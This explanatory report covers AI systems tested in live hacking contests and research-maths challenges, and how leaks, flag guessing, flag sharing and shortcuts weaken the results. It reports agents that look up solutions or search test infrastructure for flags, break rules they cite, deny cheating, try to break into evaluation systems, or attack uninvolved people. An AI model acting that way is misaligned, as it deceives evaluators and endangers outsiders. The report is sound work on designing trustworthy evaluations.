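# Testing AI in live public competitions: cheating, autonomy and the reliability of the results

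## How live competitions are used to test AI

AI developers and researchers now enter language models in public competitions, mainly hacking contests and science olympiads, and publish the results as evidence of what the models can do. A live-event evaluation tests an AI system on the tasks of a public competition, either while the competition runs or under its official procedure. Unlike a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions that researchers reuse across models, a competition usually has new tasks for each event. People attempt the same tasks, so the AI's score can be compared with theirs.

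The use of live competitions to test AI has spread quickly. In the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, run by the hacking-training company Hack The Box, 54 teams held 93 accounts for AI agents, and 17 of the 25 best-placed teams included agents (Pogorelec, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 2026). AI models have also improved quickly. By December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). Scores from 2025 are therefore out of date as a guide to what AI can do, but they remain useful for seeing how this sort of test works and how it goes wrong.

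### How a hacking contest works

A capture the flag (CTF) contest is a hacking contest in which solving a task reveals a secret string, the flag, that competitors submit for points. Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021), in *CTF Events*, surveyed these contests for the European Union's cybersecurity agency and found that most use a format called Jeopardy. The organizers write a set of separate puzzles, which teams can solve in almost any order. For each puzzle, a team downloads files, connects to a server, or both. In a reverse engineering task, the team gets a compiled program and must work out what it does. In a cryptography task, it might get an encrypted message or a flawed cipher. Other tasks put the flag on a server that the team must break into.

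Some tasks are very simple once a player sees the trick. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) describes one from an industrial security contest, where players had to examine a program without running it and were given a hint about "string theory". The solution was to list all the readable text in the file and search it for the word "flag", which returned flag{d4ng3r_z0n3_st4t1c_4n4lys1s}.

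Players can recognize the correct string by its curly-bracket wrapper. A server compares each submission with the correct string and awards the points without a judge. Some organizers fix a task's value in advance, and others lower it as more teams solve the task. A scoreboard ranks the teams, and many events break ties by speed. Afterwards, players publish writeups explaining how they solved a task.

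In attack-and-defence contests, each team controls computers running vulnerable services and must repair its own while breaking into everyone else's. Teams score points at regular intervals for the machines they hold, usually only if the services still work. Janse van Rensburg and Baker found this format much rarer at public events, because it is complicated to set up and riskier to run. Most published AI results come from task-by-task contests, where each puzzle is separate and the server marks each answer right or wrong.

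The scoring server performs only answer verification, which means checking that the submitted string is correct. Process verification would mean checking how the team got the string and who did the work. Among human players, those questions were mostly a matter for rules against cheating. They matter much more in a test of AI, which is supposed to measure how the answer was produced.

### Agents, harnesses and elicitation

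A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs tools and chooses its next steps in a loop. In a CTF, the model reads the task, issues a command, reads the output and decides what to try next, repeating this until it submits a flag or stops. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and retries. The trace is the full sequence of messages, actions and tool outputs, which people can read afterwards. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together.

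The harness can make a large difference. In 2025, Anthropic entered its model Claude in PicoCTF, a contest for high school students. Anthropic reports that Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher typed the tasks into a chat window by hand, and did far better once it had access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: better prompts, access to tools, generating several answers and picking the best, a harness that guides the model through repeated attempts, and several copies of a model criticizing one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A low score may therefore mean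 either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

### The AI vs. Humans contest

This ambiguity was the reason for one of the first public contests between AI agents and human hackers. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran the AI vs. Humans CTF with Hack The Box from 14 to 16 March 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a 48-hour contest with 20 tasks and a prize pool of $7,500. It calls the agents "fully autonomous", though entrants use that phrase to mean different things. Of the 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one task, including six AI teams.

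All 20 tasks were in cryptography or reverse engineering. Petrov and Volkov wanted to make entry as easy as possible for AI teams, so they chose tasks that a team could solve on its own computer, without interacting with a remote machine. An older Palisade agent, React&Plan, had attempted similar Hack The Box tasks, and they aimed for a difficulty at which AI would solve about half. *AI vs Human CTF Challenge*, the event's entry on CTFtime, the main public calendar of CTFs, lists the range as "Very Easy to Medium".

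Seven agents appear in the results:

| Agent | Who entered it, and with what | Tasks solved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | A security startup; custom harness, about 500 hours of development | 19 of 20 | 20 |
| Palisade Claude Code | Palisade; Anthropic's off-the-shelf coding agent with a CTF prompt | 19 of 20 | 21 |
| FCT | A frontier AI laboratory | 19 of 20 | 30 |
| imperturbable | An individual; two existing agents, 17 hours of development | 19 of 20 | 33 |
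| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 of 20 | 34 |
| Project S1ngularity | An individual | 14 of 20 | 65 |
| Palisade React&Plan | Palisade; its own earlier agent | 14 of 20 | 66 |

The agents did far better than the organizers had planned for, so the top of the table is crowded. An agent whose harness took 500 hours of work got the same score as one whose harness took 17. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that 19 human teams solved all 20 tasks, so a team that missed even one could place no higher than 20th. Below those 19 teams, speed decided the order. Anthropic reports that Claude solved 19 tasks and placed 30th, which matches the FCT row, and explains that its researcher was moving into a new apartment and started the agent 32 minutes into the two-day contest. Anthropic estimates that Claude would have placed 22nd if it had started on time.

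No AI team solved the remaining task, and only about 14% of the participating human teams did. Hack The Box says it does not know why, but suggests that the task may have required inspecting a program's memory while it ran, or that its code may have been too heavily scrambled. The first explanation fits the entrants poorly, since a harness like Claude Code is partly meant to let a model run programs and observe what happens. CAI may also have lacked time, because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who built it, write that they paused it after three hours, leaving the other 45 unused.

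The published accounts disagree on some simple counts. Petrov and Volkov list seven AI agents, four of which solved 19 tasks, while Hack The Box lists eight AI teams, five of which solved 19. Anthropic also counts eight AI teams, in a field of 161, while Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues rank CAI 21st among 163 teams. These differences are small. The choice of comparison group matters more, since CAI finished in the top 5% of registered teams but the top 13% of teams that solved at least one task.

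### Why testers use competitions

Petrov and Volkov base their case for live competitions on earlier tests that underestimated AI models. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 originally reported success rates of 5% on buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug, and 24% on advanced memory corruption. Google's Project Naptime changed the agent and raised these to 100% and 76%. On InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the first published results reached 40%, and Palisade researchers later got 92% from GPT-4o after five weeks of work. Since one team's setup can underestimate a model by that much, Petrov and Volkov argue for having many teams compete to get the most out of the models, and paying for results. They call this crowdsourced elicitation. It is cheap, and it also produces data on human performance, including how long people take on each task.

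The contest supports the idea less well than the score table first suggests. One of the four agents that solved 19 tasks was Palisade's own, an off-the-shelf product with a prompt, so the organizers could have reached the top AI score without a crowd. The table does show that a single agent's result can be misleading. Palisade had set the difficulty using React&Plan, which solved 14 tasks on the day, and an observer who saw only that result would have underestimated what AI could do.

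Better evidence came a week later at Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger contest, where CAI solved 20 of 62 tasks and Palisade's best agent solved five. Petrov and Volkov attributed their own poor result to a harness that could not interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the tasks required. Outside teams can expose this kind of weakness. The result also shows that the choice of offline tasks had raised the AI scores in the earlier contest.

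Turnout was low, though. Palisade invited nine startups, three groups or individuals doing research on hacking agents, and two frontier laboratories. Only one researcher and one laboratory accepted. The organizers suspect that the startups declined because they had customers or other ways to prove themselves, and so may not have needed a leaderboard. One other startup and three individuals joined without an invitation. A contest like this can establish a minimum for what a model can do, but it would take a far better turnout to show that nobody could have got more out of the model.

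Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions between February and June 2025 for several reasons. Public contests let it compare Claude's performance with human baselines, which ranged from high school students to professionals. The contests lasted for days, so they also tested whether Claude could keep working after filling its context window, the amount of text it can process at one time. The short timetable left no time to improve the model, though staff could still try new prompts. Some contests pitted Claude against live human attackers. The tasks were new, so in Anthropic's view the model could not have seen the answers in training.

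Claude's results varied so much between events that any one of them alone could be misleading. Three weeks after solving 19 of 20 tasks in AI vs. Humans, Claude entered PlaidCTF, one of the harder contests, and solved nothing, as did about 70% of the teams there. At an invitation-only contest run by Airbnb, it solved 13 of 30 tasks in the first hour and two more in the next two days. In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams protect a network from human attackers, it came 10th of 28 in one round and 6th of 9 in another. The comparison with other teams was loose, because the attackers went easier on Claude in the first round, and in the second it had no physical equipment, such as security cameras, to defend.

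### Three arrangements

The phrase "AI competed in a hacking contest" covers three quite different arrangements.

In an official AI track, the organizers invite AI entrants and know which accounts belong to them. Examples include AI vs. Humans and Neurogrid, which Hack The Box ran for AI teams in November 2025 while human-only teams attempted the same set of challenges. Pogorelec reports that a human team completed all 36 challenges and the best AI team completed 32. Organizers of an official track can write rules for AI entrants in advance, but they don't necessarily see how entrants operate their accounts. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025), an entrant whose agent captured 38 of 45 flags and came fifth, recalls launching the runs, watching for agents that gave up, and encouraging them to try something else.

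AI systems have since entered established human contests. In July 2026 the South Korean hacking contest CODEGATE admitted an "AI hacker" to its final as a contestant. It came 18th in the general division (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). Twenty teams had qualified for that final (박, 2026, *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*).

In a private run, researchers test their agents on an event's tasks outside the official scoreboard. For example, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared 41 participants in a live, onsite CTF, who could use AI assistance, with fully autonomous agents on the same challenges. A private run lets researchers try several models and harnesses, and repeat a run if they have the money. However, any ranking the agents receive is hypothetical. Only the researchers enforce the time limit, and they can choose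 which runs to report.

In the remaining arrangement, testers register a team like any other and compete on the human scoreboard. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, did this at three contests in 2025. At the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of that year's highest-rated events, their entry finished 25th of 368 active teams, one place below the team then ranked third in the world and one above the team ranked seventh. But Palisade's staff either pasted the tasks into ChatGPT or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and when ChatGPT produced a faulty solution they showed it the error message. The scoreboard shows a team name and a number, so outsiders know about the staff's involvement only because Reworr and colleagues described it and published transcripts.

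Many entries in 2026 don't fit neatly into any of these arrangements. The agent accounts in Hack The Box's benchmark belonged to teams that also had human members, so a high place reflects the combined performance of the people and the agent. This makes it poor evidence of the agent's own ability and a poor baseline for human performance.

### The argument behind a result

Suppose an AI system finishes 20th of 403 teams, and someone concludes that it is better at hacking than most of the people who entered. The score alone doesn't get them there. They also need five premises:

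1. The tasks were new. Neither the tasks nor their solutions were in the model's training data or anywhere it could look them up during the run.
2. The entrant found the answers by solving the tasks, and did not guess the flags or get them from someone else.
3. No person did part of the solving.
4. The human competitors worked unaided, and they were trying.
5. The sample of tasks, runs and competitors is large enough, and of the right kind, to support the claim.

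The sections that follow test each premise against what happened at real events.

Even in AI vs. Humans, a well-documented contest, none of the five is guaranteed. The developer behind imperturbable spent part of those 17 hours on prompts to stop the model from guessing flags by their meaning, which suggests that it had been doing so. Of the 403 registered teams, 245 solved nothing, and the scoreboard does not show which of them struggled for two days and which never turned up. The contest's twenty tasks came from only two categories, which is a narrow sample of hacking.

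When these premises fail, they can bias the results in different directions. Old tasks, leaked flags and human help all make an AI system look more capable than it is. Competitors who secretly use AI make the humans look stronger, while competitors who barely try make them look weaker. A small or lopsided sample can push the result up or down, and often no one can tell which.

To conclude from a poor result that a model lacks ability, one must also assume that the testers got the best out of it. In April 2025, one Claude model using one harness scored zero at PlaidCTF. That score doesn't show whether the model would have solved some of the tasks with a better harness.

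## New tasks, and solutions that appear while the event is running

Anthropic trusted live contests partly because their tasks were new, so Claude could not have seen the answers in training. However, contamination means that a task or its solution is either in a model's training data or anywhere the model can look it up. An agent with internet access can look things up for as long as it runs, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that this is possible even when a task is newer than the model. A live event therefore needs new tasks whose solutions stay private until it ends.

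### Three kinds of newness

A task can be new because nobody has published that exact task, because nobody has published a close variant of it, or because nobody has published the idea needed to solve it. Organizers can usually promise only that the exact task is unpublished.

Suppose an organizer writes a program that prints a flag one character at a time, computing each character's code as the remainder when an enormous number is divided by 256. For one character, the number is 3 raised to the power 3²⁷, which has about 3.6 trillion digits, so a player can't get the flag just by running the program. But the remainders of powers of 3 divided by 256 repeat every 64 steps, so the player can instead use the remainder of 3²⁷ divided by 64, which is 59, as the exponent. Dividing 3⁵⁹ by 256 also leaves a remainder of 59, the code for a semicolon.

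There could be nothing much like the program online, but repeating remainders have been standard number theory since Leonhard Euler's work in the eighteenth century. An agent that solves the task has recognized an old technique in an unfamiliar program. That is a real skill, and much of what human players do too, but it is poor evidence that the agent can discover new techniques.

A harder case arose in First Proof, a mathematics project that gives AI systems research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) reports tests of four systems on ten problems. Three of the systems solved Problem 2, in discrete geometry. Nobody had published that exact problem, but its author, Richard Schwartz, had published a solution to a close variant, and all three systems got their proofs by translating his. Several solutions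 used his terminology, and even the letters he used as labels, without citing his paper.

The organizers had tried to screen out such cases by having the authors try candidate problems on several models, partly to check that a nearby proof in the literature would not give the answer. They dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model found a reference from which the result followed quickly. The screening models had 30 minutes and solved none of the ten remaining problems, including Problem 2. So this kind of screening catches only the variants that the screening model exploits, and a stronger system may exploit others.

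More generally, the systems may have done better on problems close to published work. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, thought the unsolved problems tended to lie further from the existing literature but was unsure whether they were harder (quoted in Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). But on Problem 5, one system found a correct proof by a new route that impressed the referees.

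In a hacking contest, an unpublished task with an unpublished flag is enough to rule out copying at the start of the contest. Showing that the AI had an original idea takes much more evidence, and nobody can check it completely, because a close variant of the idea might be in an old paper or forgotten blog.

### How tasks stop being new

Some tasks may leak before the event opens. Organizers often want to know how hard their tasks are for AI, but testing them on a commercial chatbot gives them to the company that runs it. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) turned off the option to share their chats for training when they tested the first set of *First Proof* problems, but noted that Google would still keep the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. For the second set, the project used only models it could query without the provider retaining any data.

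During the event, any team that solves a task can leak the solution. A player might publish a writeup early, post a hint in a chat channel, or keep a solving script in a public code repository without thinking about who can read it. An agent with web access may find the writeup or the repository by itself, but a hint in a private chat is harder for it to reach unless a person passes it on.

Some contests forbid such leaks. The *Rules* of one run by a student hacking club at the University of Maribor ban players from sharing hints and from posting solutions publicly "until the competition is over", but it isn't always obvious when that is. The 2023 edition of Pointer Overflow, a beginners' contest associated with the University of Wisconsin–Stevens Point, technically ended on 21 September, when a team solved every task, but the organizers left it open until January. A player who discovered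 the contest on 11 November searched for writeups and found one for a task about tracking down information from public sources, according to *Pointer Overflow CTF 2023 Writeups*.

That is a small but documented case of a solution appearing online while people could still play. The contest had 27 tasks, and a quick search 51 days after a team had solved them all found a solution to only one. The search may have missed others in chats or repositories.

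Long events give people more time to leak solutions. In STAR Labs' contest *HEX ADVENT 2025* (2025), the organizers unlocked one task a day for 12 days and kept them all open until 31 December, so players had almost 31 days for the first task and almost 20 for the last.

Pointer Overflow's 2025 edition lasted 64 days. CTFtime lists 80 tasks, released ten a week. CAI, the agent that led the AI teams in AI vs. Humans, joined on day 51. If the organizers kept to their schedule, the newest ten tasks had then been public for two days, the other 70 for more than a week, and the average task for almost four weeks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the top three teams already had 93 to 96% of the available points, so several people knew nearly all the answers. CAI solved 44 tasks in its first eight and a half hours.

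There is no evidence that CAI used a leaked solution, or that anyone had leaked one, but its score can't rule this out. A team that starts when the tasks appear has some protection, because hardly anyone has a solution to leak yet. CAI started late, so it lacked this protection. Scoring the newest ten tasks separately would restore some of it, although two days is still long enough for a leak.

First Proof's first round went further by encouraging the public to try the problems and share their results online during the week or so that the organizers kept their own answers encrypted. A model run with web access towards the end of that week could therefore have found other people's solutions.

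### How often agents look for answers

A leaked solution inflates an agent's score only if the agent finds and uses it. The best evidence on how often agents search for solutions comes from old contest tasks, whose writeups are already online.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models from seven developers for the security company Dreadnode. They used 23 tasks of medium difficulty from Cybench, a benchmark made from past hacking contests. Every model had the same harness, which included web search, and could spend up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps on a task. Each model attempted every task once under each of three conditions:

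- The baseline prompt had no rule about cheating.
- The standard prompt required the model to solve the task legitimately, and forbade it to search for the solution or read the flag from the test's infrastructure.
- The severe prompt listed the prohibited actions in more detail, warned that the test was monitored, and threatened automatic failure.

The researchers then audited all 1,518 traces. A language model checked each trace for cheating, but it sometimes missed evidence in long traces, so the researchers also used a program to search for suspicious patterns, such as the name of a contest in a search query. The language model reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled any remaining disagreements.

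The researchers counted it as cheating to search the web for a task's solution or to look for the flag in the test's own infrastructure, but not to search for a general technique. The pass rate is the share of attempts that ended with the correct flag. Their "solve rate" excludes passes that involved cheating.

| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes without cheating | 132 | 174 | 174 |
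| Passes with cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Attempts with any cheating, successful or not | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

The standard column leaves out one model, which mostly stopped without attempting the tasks. At baseline, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, an older DeepSeek model, passed no tasks in that condition.

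The baseline solve rate of 26.1% may understate the models' ability, because it doesn't count a task as solved if the model looked up the answer, even if the model could have worked it out. At baseline, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, 11 of them with cheating. Under the standard prompt it passed 20 of the 23, all without cheating, so it must have solved at least eight of those 11 properly the second time. The pass rate isn't a reliable measure of ability either, because it includes answers the models looked up. To measure ability, the tester has to run the model again without the shortcut.

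The severe prompt reduced cheating but did not end it. Six models made no detected attempt to cheat, but eight still passed at least once by cheating. In seven traces, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Attempts that involved searching the web for the solution fell from 161 to 25, while those that involved searching the test's infrastructure rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not probed the infrastructure at baseline did so under the severe prompt.

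In a shorter version of the study under the same title, Kouremetis (2026) wrote that the prompts had backfired and made four models cheat more. The full paper treats such increases as noise, which is the safer reading because each model attempted each task only once per condition, and the researchers estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance.

Other tests have also found cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) that every model it tested for cheating on hacking tasks sometimes attempted to cheat. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark published in September, found that cheating was common among current agents on tasks ranging from coding to mathematical research.

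### Why earlier audits found so little

Two earlier audits of Cybench traces had made cheating look like a minor problem. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reported in late 2025 that CAISI had found successful cheating in 0.3% of its logs. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, the Meerkat study of April 2026 found cheating in 16 of 464 successful traces, or 3.4%.

CAISI's percentage is a share of all logs, including failures, while Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of passes. As a share of all attempts, Dreadnode's baseline figure is 78 cheated passes in 506, or 15.4%, which is still about 50 times CAISI's figure. Meerkat's 3.4% is already a share of successes, and Dreadnode's 37.1% is about 11 times as high.

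Differences between the models probably explain part of the gap. CAISI searched old logs, many from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It found only four successful cases on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, both among the newest and most capable models it covered. The agents in those logs had to reach the web through general coding tools, whereas Dreadnode gave its agents a search tool. Dreadnode's baseline also had no rule against looking up solutions, and Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other testers' default instructions may already have suppressed some cheating.

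The definitions of cheating also differ. Kouremetis and colleagues flagged a search if its wording showed that the agent was looking for the solution, even if they could not confirm that it had downloaded a writeup. Their 78 cheated passes may therefore include some where the search found nothing useful and the agent solved the task anyway. CAISI counted only successful cheating that a person had confirmed, and it calls its figures lower bounds. It also saw many more failed attempts, including guesses at flags. Every model it checked had guessed at a flag on at least one task.

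Applying all three methods to the same traces would show how much each cause matters. Until someone does that, 37.1% is best read as the share of passes that a tester should distrust when agents have a search tool and no rule against using it to find solutions, rather than as an estimate of how often AI agents cheat in general.

### From old tasks to live ones

At a live event, an agent may be just as inclined to search for the solution, but there may be nothing to find. This matters a great deal for Dreadnode's result, because 161 of the 167 baseline attempts that included cheating involved the web. If nobody has leaked a solution, searching wastes a little of the agent's time but doesn't inflate its score.

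Suppose one task in 27 has a solution online, as the player at Pointer Overflow found, and an agent looks for solutions on a third of its tasks. If the agent is equally likely to search whether or not a solution is online, and always finds one that is, it would get a ready-made answer to about one task in 80, which would barely change most scores. This rough estimate rests on one quick search at one contest, and it would be useless if a single public repository had solutions to every task.

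Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, ran three models in two harnesses at five live contests in 2025 and on a benchmark of tasks from 2017 to 2023. The average success rate was 6.3% on the live tasks and 14.4% on the old ones. The harnesses had no dedicated search tool, so the models may have done better on the old tasks because they remembered some from training. The live tasks may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues used CTFtime's ratings to argue that the difficulty was broadly similar, but they acknowledge that the ratings are crude and that they couldn't separate the two explanations.

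Searching had a much clearer effect. Adding web search to one of the harnesses raised its success rate on the old benchmark from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source. In one case, it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every flag, and printed the one it needed.

The date of a run therefore matters as much as the date of the task. Players publish writeups once a contest closes, so researchers who test an agent on the same tasks a week later can no longer assume that the solutions are unavailable, even though the tasks are recent. Dreadnode had much the same problem with its old tasks.

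### Remedies and what they cost

Blocking the internet stops entrants from looking up solutions, but it also blocks legitimate uses. Lee and colleagues point out that human players often start a task by searching for relevant techniques, which nobody regards as cheating. Many tasks also require a connection to the organizer's servers, and an agent usually needs to reach a model running on its developer's servers, so organizers need a list of permitted connections. For its second set of problems, First Proof ran the systems on its own machines and let them contact their models and do limited fetching, such as downloading papers. Organizers can't impose such limits on an entrant's own computer.

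The restrictions also have to withstand an agent that tries to get around them. In one of the AI Security Institute's tests, a configuration mistake made the task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but the institute says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

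Organisers can let agents search the internet as human players do, and log the queries so that reviewers can judge each one afterwards. Searching for a type of attack is ordinary research, but searching for the contest's name and the word "writeup" is an attempt to find the answer. The logs can be long, and Dreadnode's traces averaged about 111 messages per task. CAISI warns that reading everything by hand can take too long and that spot checks may miss rare cheating, so it recommends using AI tools to help. Asking the agent whether it cheated would take much less work, but AISI found that models didn't reliably admit it.

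Releasing every task at once, in an event lasting a day or two, leaves less time for solutions to leak. CTFtime gives no rating points to events longer than five days, so contests that count towards its global rankings are already short. Short events are harder for learners and for people who can't free up a whole weekend. Pointer Overflow is meant for beginners, and its 2026 edition runs for ten weeks, according to CTFtime's listing. An organizer who wants to keep a long format could publish a separate AI score that counts only solves within, say, 24 hours of a task's release. An agent that joined late would then get no credit for old tasks but could still earn a meaningful score on new ones.

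An embargo on writeups is easy to announce, but it delays the explanations that players learn from and is hard to enforce against someone who has already left the contest. Organizers can reduce the delay by collecting writeups privately, as STAR Labs did through an online form. The rule should give a date and time, since "the end of the competition" would have been ambiguous at Pointer Overflow in 2023. The rule should also cover agents' traces, which can contain complete solutions.

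Organizers could also record when the first known public solution to each task appeared, and report separately the solves that came before it. Most of the data already exists, because scoreboards record the time of each submission. Somebody would still have to search for leaks throughout the event, and might miss an earlier one. Counting only those solves would also exclude honest late ones, which would hurt slow teams and make hard tasks count for less. When leaks are rare, though, the rule would affect few tasks. For an agent that joined Pointer Overflow on 11 November 2023, it would have removed one task from the score, because of the one known writeup, and left 26.

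## Flags that are shared, guessed or taken without solving the task

Even when nobody has leaked a solution in public, a competitor can submit a flag without having solved the task, so a correct flag shows only that the competitor had it.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes an agent that needed to download a program to find the flag. Every download failed, so the agent never ran the program. It called the task "well-known" and produced the correct flag from its own reasoning. The test recorded this as a success. The task came from an old benchmark, so the model had probably memorized the answer.

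The same doubt can arise about human teams. In *CODEGATEgate* (2016), the hacking team LC↯BC gives its side of a dispute at that year's CODEGATE final. Ten minutes before the end, the team submitted a flag that put it in first place. An organizer asked to see the exploit, the code used to break into the task, but the player who had written it was asleep in Russia. The organizers disqualified the team for using remote help, though the team says the rules it had seen did not forbid this. LC↯BC also objected that players expect to prove a solve with a flag, not a working exploit. That convention is normal in a game, but a flag alone is weak evidence of what an AI system can do.

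### Breaking the rules and spoiling the result

Contest rules are meant to keep the competition fair, while a tester wants to know what a system can do. Some acts matter for only one of these purposes.

| What happens | Against the rules? | Effect on an AI result |
|---|---|---|
| Flag sharing: someone passes a flag to a competitor who did not solve the task | Almost always | Adds a solve the system did not earn |
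| Flag trading: two teams swap flags for different tasks | Almost always | Inflates both scores |
| Hoarding: a team solves a task but holds back the flag | At some events | Leaves the final count right but the solve times wrong |
| Guessing: a competitor submits a likely string without finding it | A few tries are usually fine, but flooding the server is not | May add a solve with no solution behind it |
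| Unintended shortcut: a competitor reaches the flag by a route the author overlooked | Usually not | Depends on which skill the tester wants to measure |
| Reading the flag from the event's own infrastructure | Almost always | Shows a skill, but not the one in the task |

The rules of cybersecure-x, a student contest, are typical in forbidding players to share flags or solutions, attack the contest's systems, or join more than one team. In a blog post about how players abuse CTFs, Gynvael Coldwind, who had played them for almost 20 years, describes flag trading as rare.

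Hoarding flags lets a team hide its lead. A reader of Coldwind's blog describes a team that kept several flags in reserve and submitted one whenever its rival caught up. RITSEC 2026 banned the practice. Hoarding doesn't affect an AI's final score, but it can distort estimates based on human solve times. Petrov and Volkov estimated from Cyber Apocalypse that AI could solve tasks that take a median participant about an hour. They timed people from when they first opened a task to when they submitted the flag. A few hoarders would barely change the median, but if many teams had solved a task in 20 minutes and kept the flag until the next day, the task would have looked much harder than it was, and an AI that solved it would have looked more capable.

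### Guessing and submission limits

Many flags contain a phrase that describes the trick to solving the task, so an agent that half understands the task may be able to guess the flag. Organizers can prevent this by adding random characters. According to the guide *Flag providers*, the contest software rCTF can add ten characters with 16 possible values each, which makes about 1.1 trillion possible endings.

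Short answers can be guessed. *Preventing Cheating in Hands-on Lab Assignments* (Vykopal, Švábenský and colleagues, 2022) describes a university lab exercise in which each student's system had a password between 1300 and 2000, with one number excluded. If a task's answer is such a password, there are only 700 possibilities, and a script that submits one guess per second would find it in under 12 minutes. With the course's limit of five attempts, someone who knows the range and guesses at random has a 1 in 140 chance.

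A limit that strict would be awkward at a public contest, where wrong answers are common. In the undergraduate division of iCTF (2026), teams submitted 284 correct flags and 2,318 incorrect ones, about eight mistakes per solve. In *Things we will not implement*, rCTF's developers argue that caps punish typos but do little to stop automated guessing, and they prefer to limit how fast a team can submit. Caps also give teams a reason to open extra accounts. In camel4.dev's *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026), an organizer of BYUCTF, a contest run by students at Brigham Young University, reports that extra accounts were the most common form of cheating the organizers detected apart from AI use. Teams entered a second time to get more attempts at tasks that involved finding information in public sources.

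Organizers of an AI test could publish the number of wrong submissions alongside each solve. Forty wrong tries would be a good reason to discount a solve if the answer were a four-digit number, but would hardly matter if it were a long random string.

### Shortcuts and stolen flags

In one of Vykopal and colleagues' tasks, students had to intercept network traffic and read the contents of a file from it. One student instead printed the file on the server and submitted the correct answer. The instructors found out only because they had picked four students at random to demonstrate their work on a video call, and they took the point away.

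A CTF team that solves a task by a shortcut would probably keep its points. rCTF's guide *During the CTF* advises organizers to leave a task unchanged once a team has solved it, even if another team later finds an unintended solution, and to add a "revenge" task instead. Suppose an AI is meant to reach a protected file by intercepting traffic but finds a shortcut. This is a real success if the tester wants to know whether the AI can get the file, and it may even show more ingenuity than the planned route, but it provides no evidence about whether the AI can intercept traffic. Results are therefore more useful if they include the route as well as the solve.

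Competitors can also find other people's work on a shared server. Coldwind describes players searching its folder of temporary files for exploits that earlier teams had forgotten to delete. An AI agent might find one while listing files as a routine step. Organizers can prevent this by giving each team its own copy of the server.

Access to the event's infrastructure can expose all the flags. LC↯BC says it controlled every game server at the 2016 final and could have submitted every flag. It also says it properly solved every task it submitted, but the scoreboard would have looked the same if it had stolen those flags. AI agents may also go well outside a task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its hacking test.

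*NIZKCTF* (2017) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a team prove that it has a flag without revealing it. This makes flags harder to steal from the platform, but a valid proof doesn't show how the team got the flag.

### How per-team flags expose sharing

Suppose every team's flag for a task is flag{river}.

1. Team A solves the task and submits flag{river}.
2. A player on Team A sends the string to Team B.
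3. Team B submits it, and the server finds a match and awards the points.

The log now contains two correct submissions. Team B's looks like any other solve, unless its timing gives it away.

The software can also put a different flag in each team's copy of the task, such as flag{river_4c47b19907} for Team A and flag{river_26e845e938} for Team B, and record which team has which. If Team B submits Team A's flag, the server can recognize whose it is. Team B is very unlikely to have guessed ten random characters, so the flag almost certainly came from Team A's copy, perhaps through someone else. The rCTF platform accepts such a flag but records the solve as cheated. GZCTF, another platform, alerts the organizers and shows the team the usual message for a wrong answer.

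The organizer also needs a way to put a different flag in each team's task. This is fairly easy if each team gets its own server, but harder if everyone downloads the same file. GZCTF can generate a separate file for each team, as its guide *Challenge management* explains. The offline tasks in AI vs. Humans were the kind that would need these separate files.

### How much sharing organizers have found

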